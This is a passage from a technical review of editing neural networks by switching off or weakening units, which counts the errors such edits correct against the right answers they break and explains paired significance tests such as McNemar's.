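Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then switched off units one at a time and measured the effect on the test loss. The rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for small photos, so in the second network the selective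 units mattered less. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a summary for general readers, concludes that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy but found the opposite for the worst-hit class, which lost more accuracy when the unit was more selective. The two results are compatible because, with 365 classes of equal size, switching off a unit that supports only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, even if every sample in that class goes from right to wrong. A later critique, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), considers even the class effects unimpressive, at about 8% on average and 50% in one extreme case.

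In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. Penalising it raised one network's test accuracy by more than two points, and another network could lose nearly all its selectivity with a drop in accuracy of about two points. Rewarding it lowered accuracy in every network they tried. A network can therefore learn to do without selective units, but one that has already learned to use them may still depend on them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that removing selective units does more harm early in training than later.

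The most useful finding for choosing units comes from *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), which sorted the units in each layer of four image networks into 16 groups by selectivity and average activation, then switched off one group at a time. Switching off the group that was both highly selective and highly active did the most damage in all four networks, whereas switching off units that were only highly selective often did little. The margin formula suggests why. A unit that averages 0.01 on cats and zero on everything else has a selectivity of 1, but it hardly changes any score unless its weights are enormous. If a unit clearly responds to one subject, that helps to predict which class will suffer when the unit is switched off, but it doesn't guarantee that the damage will be small.

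### Units that serve several classes

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) examines units that several classes share in a general-purpose audio network. Zeroing 26 units that respond to both classical music and jazz raised accuracy on country and pop, while zeroing 26 random units changed nothing. The paper suggests that the network had misclassified some country and pop tracks because it relied too much on the shared units. In a second test, zeroing 22 units that respond to both angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on both emotions. The visible effect of zeroing shared units was therefore to correct errors they had caused in the first test and to break right answers they had supported in the second.

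In language models, different classes share many units. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, listed the 30% of units that respond most strongly to each class of text. For positive and negative film reviews, the two lists overlapped by more than 60% in GPT-2, while random lists of that size would share about 30% of their units. They then tried to erase one class at a time by zeroing the units most active for it in the second-to-last layer. On news articles in four categories, with half the units off, GPT-2's accuracy fell by 87.1 points on the target category and 15.5 on the others. In BERT, another language model, accuracy fell by 27.1 points on the target category and rose by 1.2 on the others. One would expect a small rise if BERT had previously misclassified some of the other articles as the target category.

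Haider and colleagues also tested a narrower edit, which zeroes a unit only when its activation lies in the range typical of the target class. In GPT-2, the target category still lost 84.9 points, but the loss on the others shrank to 6.3. This comes closer to the ideal of a unit that is active only on the errors. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the other categories still lost 48.4 points. The narrower edit also can't separate the labelled apple from the iPod seen from the back, since the letters unit has the same activation on both.

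Switching off some units cannot target one meaning of a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested words with two senses and found that removing units that do not distinguish the senses of "match" damaged both equally. Removing units that distinguish them was 5.5 times as targeted. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) found that later layers of an image network, ResNet-50, have more units whose strongest images fall into several distinct groups. The formula is most reliable near the output, but the units there may be the hardest to remove without creating new errors.

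### How other units compensate

If several units carry the same information, switching off one of them has little effect. Leavitt and Morcos give this as a reason single-unit tests can mislead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of language models, shows that a backup component can look irrelevant until the main ones are removed. It therefore ranks components by how much their importance grows once the main ones are gone. A repair can fail for the same reason when either of two units is enough to keep a prediction wrong, because switching off only one leaves the error in place.

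Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured how such effects add up in an image classifier. They replaced the output of whole blocks, which are much larger than single units, with each block's average output. On 50,000 images, removing one of the six attention blocks in the smallest model lowered accuracy by about half a point on average. Removing all six lowered it by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of the separate losses. Someone who tests units one by one and then switches off all the harmless-looking ones could therefore break far more samples than the individual tests suggest.

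A network can compensate for a weakened unit without switching on a backup, because later units that already opposed its signal can oppose it less. Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged statements true or false. One or two units in each model accounted for just over half of the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The researchers weakened the signal from these units step by step and measured how the contributions of later units changed. Of 81 later units and combinations of units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of those 68, 52 already opposed the main signal in the unedited model, and their opposition shrank as the signal did. These proportions may not hold for units in general, because the researchers had selected units with clear links to words for truth and falsehood.

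If other units counteract the one switched off, the edit would correct fewer samples and break fewer than the unit's direct effect predicts. Switching off a unit that favours a wrong class also makes the units that were suppressing that class suppress it less, so its score falls by less than predicted. For the same reason, some right answers that depended on the unit stay right. The amount of compensation can differ from sample to sample, so getting the actual counts requires running the edited network.

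### Activation patterns the network never learned to handle

Forcing one activation to a fixed value can also create a combination of activations that no real input produces, even if each value is ordinary on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for swaps of single activations between inputs. In the simplest case, two units' activations on real inputs fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first activation from a point on the right edge and the second from a point on the top edge gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. A fixed value can do the same, for example by silencing only one of two units that are always active together.

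Some of these patterns are harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues show in constructed examples that the network can then behave as expected on the tested inputs but change its behaviour on others. A repair that activates such pathways could correct the errors in a selection set and break kinds of samples that the set doesn't contain. Switching off units in the last hidden layer doesn't carry this risk, because only a weighted sum follows and the margin formula holds for any combination of activations.

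A control can help show whether an edit corrects errors by removing their cause or just by disturbing the network. For each block, Kousar and Zia added a disturbance of the same size as the real removal but shuffled it across the block's channels, so it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the average damage from shuffled and real removals differed by only 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, another image network, they differed by up to 8.75 points in one layer. If a shuffled edit corrects as many samples as the real one, the corrections are weak evidence that the chosen units had caused the errors.

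## What experiments counted and what they left out

Few published experiments on switching off or weakening units report the whole outcome table. Some tested the edit only on samples the network got wrong, where there were no correct answers to break. Others compared two overall rates, which shows only the difference between corrections and breaks. Levin and colleagues and Mammadova worked on image classifiers, and three more recent studies concern language models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict false answers and scaled their activations up and down. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether such neurons work across different subjects. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, weakened neurons linked to biased answers.

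| Study | Network | Edit | Samples | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Up to 100 filters off, chosen for each image | Misclassified images only | Share corrected, changes in probability | Breaks |
| Mammadova | Fully connected network for brain scans | Weak activations multiplied by 0.44 | Misclassified training scans, then a test set | Share corrected on the first, accuracy on the second | Corrections and breaks on the test set |
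| Gao and colleagues | Six language models | Under 0.1% of neurons multiplied by 0 to 3 | Four tests of compliance | Compliance rates | Factual answers corrected and broken |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three language models | Under 0.1% of neurons multiplied by 0 to 3 | 200 questions in each of six subjects | Change in the rate of wrong answers | Corrections and breaks |
| Nadeem and colleagues | Two language models | Selected neurons zeroed, or weakened according to context | Tests of political and social bias | Share of biased answers, quality scores | Answers that became biased or got worse |

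### Filters chosen separately for each image

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25,000 filters. It misclassified more than 10,000 of the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. For each misclassified image, Levin and colleagues ranked the filters by how unusually sensitive the loss was to them, then switched off more and more filters, starting from the top of the ranking. The share of these images corrected peaked at 12%, with about 30 filters off.

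Switching off random filters also corrected some images, but the share grew much more slowly and never exceeded the share for the top-ranked filters. Switching off even the lowest-ranked filters corrected a few. Some corrections are therefore not evidence of what caused the error, as expected for images whose top two scores are nearly tied. Still, the comparison supports the diagnosis that the top-ranked filters contributed more to these errors than other filters did.

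The changes in probability explain why so few images were corrected. With the 100 top-ranked filters off, the probability of the wrongly predicted class fell by up to 30 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for random filters. But the probability of the true class never rose by as much as two points. It peaked at around 20 filters, and switching off more eventually lowered it. Most of the probability lost by the predicted class must therefore have gone to other wrong classes. Levin and colleagues plausibly suggest that removing the filters an image is most sensitive to destroys useful information along with the fault.

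This procedure can't repair predictions on unlabelled images, because the ranking requires the true label, and anyone who has the label doesn't need the prediction. Using the network's own prediction as the label wouldn't help, because the loss would be computed with the wrong answer as the target. The researchers also tried the edit only on misclassified images, which can't be identified without labels.

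A usable repair would have to switch off the same filters for every image. The experiment gives little guidance on which filters to choose, because its ranking deliberately favours filters that matter unusually much for one image but not for others. It also gives no count of the correct predictions broken, because no correctly classified image went through an edited network. If a fixed edit corrected 12% of the errors in a network with 80% accuracy, it could break at most 3% of the correct predictions before overall accuracy fell.

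A second experiment comes closer to testing a repair. Levin and colleagues adjusted the most sensitive filters by one training step on a single misclassified image, then looked at the ten most similar errors in a separately collected set of photos. Adjusting these filters corrected more of the similar errors than adjusting random filters, so the change carried over to images that weren't used to make it. However, they chose the similar images only from those the network had misclassified, so this experiment doesn't count breaks either. They state that they aren't proposing a new repair method and are only checking whether the filters were responsible for the errors. The results are much better evidence on that question than on accuracy.

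### A 90% correction rate and a three-point gain

Mammadova applied one fixed rule to every scan. To find it, Mammadova tried ten factors from 1 to 5 for strong activations and ten from 0 to 1 for weak ones, and scored each of the 100 pairs by the share of misclassified scans it corrected. The best pair left strong activations unchanged and multiplied weak ones by 0.44. This reduces the weak activations, although Mammadova describes it as boosting them. The edit therefore partially deactivates the weaker neurons, and it affects a different set on each scan.

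The edit corrected 90% of the misclassified scans used in the search. On the full test set, accuracy rose from 79% to 82%. The gain would be this small only if the edit made many correct answers wrong or fixed a much smaller share of new errors.

Before the edit, the network got 21% of the test scans wrong. Correcting 90% of those would have added 0.9 × 21 = 18.9 percentage points to accuracy. Accuracy rose by only 3 points, so in that case the edit must also have created new errors on 15.9% of all the scans, or about a fifth of those the network had previously got right. The table shows this case and two others that produce a three-point gain.

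| Repair rate on the test set | Corrected, per 100 scans | Newly broken, per 100 scans | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 10.5 | 7.5 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 18.9 | 15.9 | 20% |

Mammadova concludes that the method preserves correct predictions while fixing some errors. That would be true in the first row, where the repair rate is 14% instead of 90%. In the last row, the edited network would misclassify one in five of the patients the original network had classified correctly. The published accuracies are consistent with both cases. A repair rate tuned on errors alone often falls on new samples, so the truth may be closer to the first row. Comparing the network's predictions before and after the edit would have settled the question.

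The number of scans behind the three-point gain is uncertain. Mammadova describes keeping 10% of the dataset's 3,264 scans for testing, which would be about 326 scans with about 66 errors. But the thesis reports 215 misclassified test scans, which at the same error rate implies a test set of about 1,065. The net gain is therefore about 10 scans or about 32, depending on which description is right. Elsewhere, the thesis reports a test accuracy of about 82% for the unmodified baseline, the same as for the edited network. If that figure comes from a second training run, then retraining the network can change its accuracy as much as the edit did.

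The gains were larger in networks with less training. After 10 passes through the training data, the same kind of network reached 60.0% accuracy, and the edit raised this to 74.4%. After 20 passes, the edit raised accuracy from 73.6% to 78.2%. Each new error would have to be offset by another correction, so the edit must have corrected at least 36% of the errors in the first case and at least 17% in the second. These are the thesis's best results because the edit must have corrected many errors, however many it created. They are a weaker reason to edit a finished network, since ten more passes of ordinary training improved the first network almost as much as the edit did.

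In a later experiment, Mammadova compared four rules for separating strong activations from weak ones, each with 24 pairs of factors, on 100 test scans. The unmodified network got 87 scans right, and none of the 96 edited versions did better. The pair closest to the earlier optimum, with factors of 1.0 and 0.5, scored 82 under Mammadova's original rule and between 43 and 51 under the other three. Nearly the same edit as the one that scored 82 had gained three points on an earlier test. The unmodified network made 13 errors, so the edit that scored 82 fixed at most 13 and broke between 5 and 18 right answers.

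Many of the settings that tied with the unmodified network hardly amount to an edit. For example, doubling every activation scored 87 under three of the four rules, which is unsurprising because multiplying everything by the same number largely preserves the order of the class scores. The comparison also included a random rule, which should have served as a control. Its results depended only on the factor for weak activations, whether strong activations were doubled or set to zero. The rule had apparently put almost every neuron in the weak group, so it can't show what happens when an edit of the same size targets the wrong neurons.

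### Neurons that predict false answers

Language models sometimes give false answers that sound plausible, which researchers call hallucinations. Gao and colleagues asked models each general-knowledge question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was producing the answer. They trained a simple classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. Fewer than one in a thousand neurons were left with positive weights, and these are the "H-neurons".

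On general-knowledge questions, classifiers based on these neurons distinguished false answers from true ones with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers based on the same number of random neurons. Because a neuron that predicts an error may not cause it, Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and observed how the models behaved.

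The researchers measured compliance, meaning a model's tendency to go along with a prompt when it shouldn't. One test used questions with false premises, and another supplied misleading background text. The other two tested whether a model would give up a right answer when challenged and whether it would follow harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose when the researchers amplified the neurons and fell when they suppressed them, though not steadily in every model. The average slope was about 3 percentage points per unit of the scaling factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Switching the neurons off completely lowers the factor by one unit, so at that rate compliance would fall by two or three points.

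None of the four tests counts how many false answers to ordinary questions became true, or how many true ones became false. The test with challenges comes closest. It measures how often a model abandons a correct first answer and ends with a wrong one, which is the break rate of the model's revision. It doesn't measure how often a challenge leads the model to correct a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score even if it repeated all its original errors.

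The test with misleading text shows that the counts also depend on what the researcher defines as right. In its answer key, the correct answer is the one given in the supplied text, even when that text is false. Gao and colleagues treat agreement with this key as compliance, so they count a fall in the test's accuracy as an improvement. That makes sense for a model that should resist false claims, but the same changes would count as newly broken samples in a model meant to answer from a company's documents.

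Gao and colleagues used factual accuracy at one point, to decide how many neurons to select. They chose the setting with the highest sum of detection accuracy and accuracy on general-knowledge questions, the latter measured with the selected neurons suppressed. This guards against choosing neurons the model needs, but the accuracy figure is net and doesn't separate errors fixed from errors created. They are cautious about using the neurons to repair the model, and conclude that simple suppression or amplification is "insufficient for effective control" because it has to be balanced against the model's helpfulness.

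Vaddi and Vaddi measured the effect on wrong answers directly. They identified H-neurons separately for six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and flaws in code. They then scaled the neurons' activations in three models, two of which Gao and colleagues had also studied. Switching off a subject's neurons raised the rate of wrong answers in that subject by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 percentage points. Scaling random neurons made practically no difference.

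Three models each answered 200 questions in each of six subjects, giving 3,600 answers, so a change of 0.0019 is a net increase of about seven wrong answers. That could be seven new errors and no corrections, or 307 new errors and 300 corrections. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret the result as evidence that the neurons are markers of hallucination with little causal influence. That interpretation requires that few answers changed in total, which a small net change doesn't guarantee.

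Their significance test allows a rough estimate of the missing counts. A paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error, and the reported p-value of 0.316 corresponds to a ratio of about 1, so the standard error was also about 0.0019. Each answer adds one error, removes one or changes nothing. The variance per answer is therefore close to the churn, which gives:

churn ≈ number of answers × (standard error)² ≈ 3,600 × 0.0019² ≈ 1.3%

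That would be about 47 changed answers, roughly 27 broken and 20 corrected. The estimate assumes that answers changed independently, so it could be well off. Still, it suggests that the edit changed few answers, rather than breaking hundreds and correcting hundreds of others.

The averages could also hide differences between subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi found that some neurons that predicted errors in one subject predicted right answers in another. In one model, a classifier trained on code ranked answers about moral questions almost backwards, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. They warn that suppressing such neurons might increase errors in the second subject. In their suppression experiment, the average change outside the subject for which they had chosen the neurons was only 0.0001, but the experiment didn't include the model with the reversed ranking.

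Gao and colleagues found that the neurons influence how readily a model goes along with a prompt, while Vaddi and Vaddi found almost no effect on whether its answers are right. These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because they concern different outcomes and the two studies selected their neurons from different data. For reducing factual errors, the second result matters more because it measures whether answers are right, though only as a net change.

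### Removing neurons for good or only when needed

Nadeem and colleagues give a clearer example of how an edit can harm a model's answers to inputs it already handled well. They studied two language models with about seven billion parameters and traced biased answers to particular neurons. They then tested whether it is better to switch these neurons off permanently or to weaken them only in conversations where that is needed. They argue for weakening them selectively because a neuron that contributes to a stereotype in one conversation may carry ordinary facts in another.

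Among the tested variants of the method, permanently zeroing the neurons produced the largest immediate reduction in bias. It also made answers shorter, off-topic and less specific, even when the prompt was neutral. The table gives quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for permanent zeroing and for the context-dependent version.

| Version | Knowledge | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
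| Permanent zeroing | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Context-dependent weakening | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The difference is large and consistent, and it shows that permanent zeroing did more damage than the alternative. However, the comparison has no row for the unedited model, so it does not show how many good answers zeroing spoiled. To count these breaks, someone would have to judge the answer to each neutral prompt before and after the edit and record which ones went from acceptable to unacceptable.

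Permanent removal reduced bias the most only in this comparison. In the main experiments, which used a different method to remove neurons, context-dependent weakening usually left less bias than removal. For example, 46.7% of the model Mistral's answers to political questions in English were biased before any edit, 21.7% after removal and 17.3% after context-dependent weakening. In Pashto, the figures were 75.8%, 54.3% and 31.0%.

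One exception was a set of conversations meant to trick the model into biased statements. Mistral's share of biased answers rose from 22.5% to 29.4% with context-dependent weakening, and removal left it almost unchanged at 22.0%. If both runs used the same conversations, the weakening turned at least 6.9% of all answers from unbiased to biased. This result contradicts Nadeem and colleagues' claim that the reduction in bias was consistent across all types of conversation. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since the models chose their words partly at random.

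The published formula for the weakening may not match the edit the researchers tested. It multiplies the selected neurons' activations by σ(S + 0.8C), where S is the bias score for the current answer, C measures how strongly biased ideas persist in the conversation, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The factor is 0.5 when both scores are zero and rises towards 1 as they increase, so the formula as printed weakens the neurons most when there is no bias and least when there is a lot. It may only be missing a minus sign, but anyone reproducing the results would need to check the code.

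### Weight repairs that count the damage

Researchers who repair image classifiers by changing weights have been more careful about breaks. Their methods are not deactivations, but the same counts would work for a search over units to switch off. Arachne, the search method by Sohn and colleagues, changes only weights that lead into the output layer. It looks for weights that strongly affect both the loss and the output on the chosen errors, usually about five of them. It then tries many combinations of new values and keeps those with the highest value of:

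fitness = (N_patched + 1)/(L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1)/(L_pos + 1)

N_patched is the number of chosen errors that the new weights correct, and N_intact is the number of chosen right samples that stay right. L_neg is the network's loss on the chosen errors, and L_pos is its loss on the chosen right samples. If the losses stay fixed, each correction adds 1/(L_neg + 1) to the fitness, and each right sample that becomes wrong subtracts 1/(L_pos + 1). The loss is normally much higher on errors than on right samples, so a new error lowers the fitness more than a correction raises it. For instance, if L_neg is 2 and L_pos is 0.1, a correction adds 0.33 and a new error subtracts 0.91.

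This penalty applies only to breaks among the 200 correctly classified samples that the search uses. Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on three deliberately undertrained networks, including one for photos of clothing that classified about 51,000 of its 60,000 training images correctly. The search used only about one in 256 of those correctly classified images. An edit that broke one in a thousand of them would spoil about 51 images but have an 82% chance of leaving all 200 samples correct.

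This happened when Arachne tried to correct five shirts that the network had classified as T-shirts. The average break rate on the 200 samples was 0.00 to two decimal places, but average accuracy over all the training images fell from 85.26% to 85.04%. That is a net loss of about 132 images, so the average repair must have broken at least that many. The two results are consistent because a break rate of 0.26%, or 0.0026, rounds to 0.00.

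The Arachne experiments also counted corrected and broken images separately for each class, which is rare in this literature. In a network that sorted images into ten classes, the most frequent error was classifying cats as dogs. Arachne reduced this error by 27.5% on the training images and by 21.3% on the test images, but it also made the network classify some dogs as cats. The other classes changed little. Test accuracy rose only from 69.99% to 70.07%, a net gain of 8 images out of 10,000. Accuracy alone would not show that the repair had fixed errors on cats while creating errors on dogs.

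A break rate of zero can mean that the edit did nothing. When Sohn and colleagues let the search change randomly chosen weights, it broke none of the 200 samples but corrected no errors in any of the three networks. With the weights Arachne selected, the search corrected a single chosen error in 20%, 37% and 63% of attempts, depending on the network.

Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with retraining, using the same small set of errors and correctly classified samples for both. Which method did better depended on the measure. For birds classified as deer, retraining corrected 75% of the chosen errors and broke about 1% of the correctly classified samples, while Arachne corrected 44% and broke almost none. Sohn and colleagues call an attempt successful if it corrects at least one error and breaks none of the 200 correctly classified samples. By this standard, Arachne succeeded in 80% of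 attempts and retraining in only 20%, but an attempt that corrects all five errors still fails if it breaks a single sample.

Retraining did better on accuracy. On the clothing photos, it raised training accuracy from 85.26% to 85.51%, a net gain of about 150 images. If it broke 1% of the images the network had classified correctly, or about 510, it must have corrected about 660. A user who only wants more right answers would choose retraining, but one who has already checked the network's right answers and relies on them might prefer Arachne.

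Tokui and colleagues tried to prevent breaks at an earlier stage. They point out that Arachne uses only errors to choose which weights to change, so it may choose weights that many right answers also need. Their method, NeuRecover, compares the finished network with a copy saved one pass earlier in training. It selects weights that changed a lot between the two copies and strongly affect samples whose answers went from right to wrong. It then excludes weights that strongly affect samples whose answers went from wrong to right, and searches for better values for the rest.

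NeuRecover is based on the idea that a network that recently classified a sample correctly should need only a small change to do so again. Tokui and colleagues report that it often broke less than a quarter as many samples as Arachne, and sometimes only a tenth as many. When it was used to correct one specific type of error, its break rate stayed below 2%, often a tenth of the rate for retraining. But they describe using the test data to find the samples whose classification had changed. If they counted breaks on the same data, the results may be somewhat better than NeuRecover would achieve on new images.

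Even a break rate below 2% can be too high for an accurate network. If a network gets 95% of answers right, a repair that breaks 1.5% of those has to correct 28.5% of the errors to keep accuracy from falling. The under-trained network that Sohn and colleagues used for traffic signs had a test accuracy of 81%, so a repair with the same break rate would have to correct only about 6% of its errors.

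## Testing whether the gain is more than chance

Edits A and B both raised accuracy from 80% to 81% on 1,000 test samples. Another 1,000 samples from the same source would have given somewhat different counts, and perhaps no gain. A significance test measures how likely this variation would be to produce a gain at least this large if the edit had no true effect on accuracy. The tests below assume that the samples are independent and that the researcher chose the edit before testing it on them. Trying many candidate units on the same samples violates the second assumption.

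### Comparing the two runs in pairs

Someone who knows only the two accuracies might treat them like opinion polls of two separate groups. An accuracy p measured on N samples has variance p(1 − p)/N, and for separate groups the variances add up:

0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.81 × 0.19/1,000 ≈ 0.00031

The square root of this is the standard error, about 1.8 percentage points. The difference typically varies by about this much through chance alone, so a one-point gain would not be unusual. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the edit had no true effect, is 0.57 for both edits.

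This calculation is wrong because both runs used the same samples. A test set with many hard photos lowers both accuracies, so much of that variation cancels in the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, compare this to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment. For a typical compressed language model, with accuracy near 50% and churn near 10%, they calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, which makes real losses look like noise.

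### McNemar's test as a coin toss

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard test in 1947. It uses only the samples that change from wrong to right or from right to wrong, because the others contribute equally to both accuracies. By the accuracy identity, the true gain is zero exactly when corrections and breaks are equally likely. Each changed sample is then like the toss of a fair coin, and the test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

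With n changed samples, the probability of exactly x breaks is C(n, x)/2ⁿ, where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x samples from n. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the sum of these probabilities from x = 0 to the smaller of the two counts. The doubling accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction.

Edit A changed 10 samples and corrected all of them. Ten heads in ten tosses has a probability of 1/1,024, so the two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Edit B changed 110 samples, with 60 corrections and 50 breaks. A fair coin gives 50 tails or fewer in 110 tosses about 19.5% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.39. The same one-point gain is therefore strong evidence of a real improvement for edit A and very weak evidence for edit B.

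The exact test is conservative when few samples change. Five corrections and no breaks give a p-value of 0.063, so an edit that changes only five samples can never be significant at the usual 5% level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p variant, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference, its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The mid-p value is 0.031 for five corrections and no breaks. For edit B it is 0.34, so the conclusion is the same as with the exact test.

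With more than about 20 changed samples, a quick approximation is enough. The difference between corrections and breaks has to exceed about twice the square root of their sum. Edit B changed 110 samples, so the difference would have to exceed about 21, but it is only 10. The edit would have needed about 66 corrections and 44 breaks.

This rule can sometimes show that a change is more than chance without the separate counts. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of their scene classifier, it classified 256 fewer of 36,500 images correctly. Chance could explain that loss only if the edit had changed the outcome on about 17,000 images, nearly half the set, which is hardly plausible for so few units.

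This method can't show whether Mammadova's gain on brain scans, from 79% to 82%, is more than chance. On a test set of 326 scans, the gain could come from 10 corrections and no breaks (p = 0.002) or from 62 corrections and 52 breaks (p = 0.40).

### An interval for the gain

A p-value doesn't show how large the true gain might be. To estimate that, score each sample +1 if the edit corrects it, −1 if the edit breaks it and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain. The squared scores are 1 for every changed sample and 0 for the rest, so their average is the churn. The variance of the scores is therefore churn − gain², which gives:

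standard error of the gain = √((churn − gain²)/N)

The gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gain in about 95% of repeated experiments.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and newly broken | 10 and 0 | 60 and 50 |
| p-value if the runs are treated as separate groups | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.002 | 0.39 |
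| Standard error of the gain | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | +0.4 to +1.6 points | about −1 to +3 points |

Edit B may still be better, because its true gain could be as high as three points, while edit A's is unlikely to exceed 1.6. But edit B could also lower accuracy by a point, and only more samples can narrow the range.

### How many samples a test needs

To plan a test, the researcher chooses the smallest gain worth detecting and the chance of detecting it, called the power, which is usually 80%. An estimate counts as significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To land beyond that point 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in total. Solving for the number of samples gives:

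N = 2.80² × (churn − gain²)/gain²

At 11% churn, detecting a one-point gain takes about 8,600 samples (7.85 × 0.1099/0.0001). If churn is 1% and every change is a correction, about 780 are enough. Churn is rarely known in advance, but running both versions on unlabelled samples and counting the changed predictions gives an upper limit.

The formula also gives the smallest gain that a test set of a given size can reliably detect. With 1,000 samples and 11% churn, that gain is 2.9 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this calculation to two ways of selecting frames for a model that answers questions about videos. Out of 200 questions, the model answered 18 correctly only with the first method and 17 correctly only with the second. At that churn, the test could reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 points or more, so the near tie is very little evidence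 about which method is better.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checks whether public rankings of language models use enough questions to support the differences they show. It divides the actual number of questions by the number the formula requires for the observed difference, and calls a comparison unresolved if the ratio is below 1. Of 40 comparisons between models with seven or eight billion parameters, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with a difference of two points or less. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models were unresolved.

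The ratio is 0.12 for edit B and 1.3 for edit A. As Kotawala points out, for a single comparison the ratio gives no more information than the p-value. It is useful mainly for estimating how many times larger the test set would have to be.

Standard sample-size calculators can give the wrong number. Many are designed for separate groups, and users may try to adjust for pairing by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation between the two runs. Kotawala shows that this gives only about half the required number with three of five common formulas and programs. For example, distinguishing accuracies of 65% and 60% at a correlation of 0.3 requires 1,028 samples, but the shortcut gives 515.

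The formula also assumes that each sample provides separate evidence. MMLU-Pro groups its questions into 14 subjects, and a model that is better at one subject tends to gain on many of that subject's questions at once. When Kotawala allowed for this, six of the nine pairs were unresolved instead of four. The number of questions required for the fourth and fifth models rose from 432 to about 13,600, even though their accuracies differed by 6.6 points. An image test set has the same problem if it contains several scans of one patient or many frames from one video. If an edit corrects 10 scans of the same patient, the evidence is closer to that from one corrected case than from ten.

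### Small losses in language models

Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided McNemar's test to find out whether compression had made language models worse. The one-sided version counts a result as evidence of harm only if compression broke more answers than it fixed. The table shows four of their comparisons, with 25,282 questions for the smaller model and 20,282 for the larger one.

| Model and change | Corrected | Newly broken | Churn | Change in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
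|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same program run again | 168 | 163 | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, weights and activations in 8 bits | 1,106 | 1,095 | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, attention values in 8 bits | 1,042 | 1,241 | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, attention values in 8 bits | 395 | 453 | 4.2% | −0.29 points | 0.025 |

The second and third rows have almost the same churn, but only the third shows a loss. A rule that rejects any model with more than 5% churn would reject both. That rule would accept the larger model in the last row, and so would a rule that allows losses of up to two points. These fixed thresholds fail because neither accounts for both the direction of the changes and the number of samples.

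Kübler and colleagues conclude that their tests can detect losses as small as 0.3%, but the last row is only moderate evidence for that. They tested 13 compressed versions, and if all 13 had been harmless, there would still have been about a 28% chance of at least one p-value of 0.025 or lower. The evidence for the 0.79-point loss is much stronger.

Changes to hardware or software that should have made no difference still changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of outcomes. None of these runs showed a significant loss of accuracy, because the changes fixed about as many errors as they created. A deactivation with a similar balance has at most a small effect on accuracy, though it may still matter to the people whose samples the network now gets wrong.

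### Why a non-significant loss does not clear an edit

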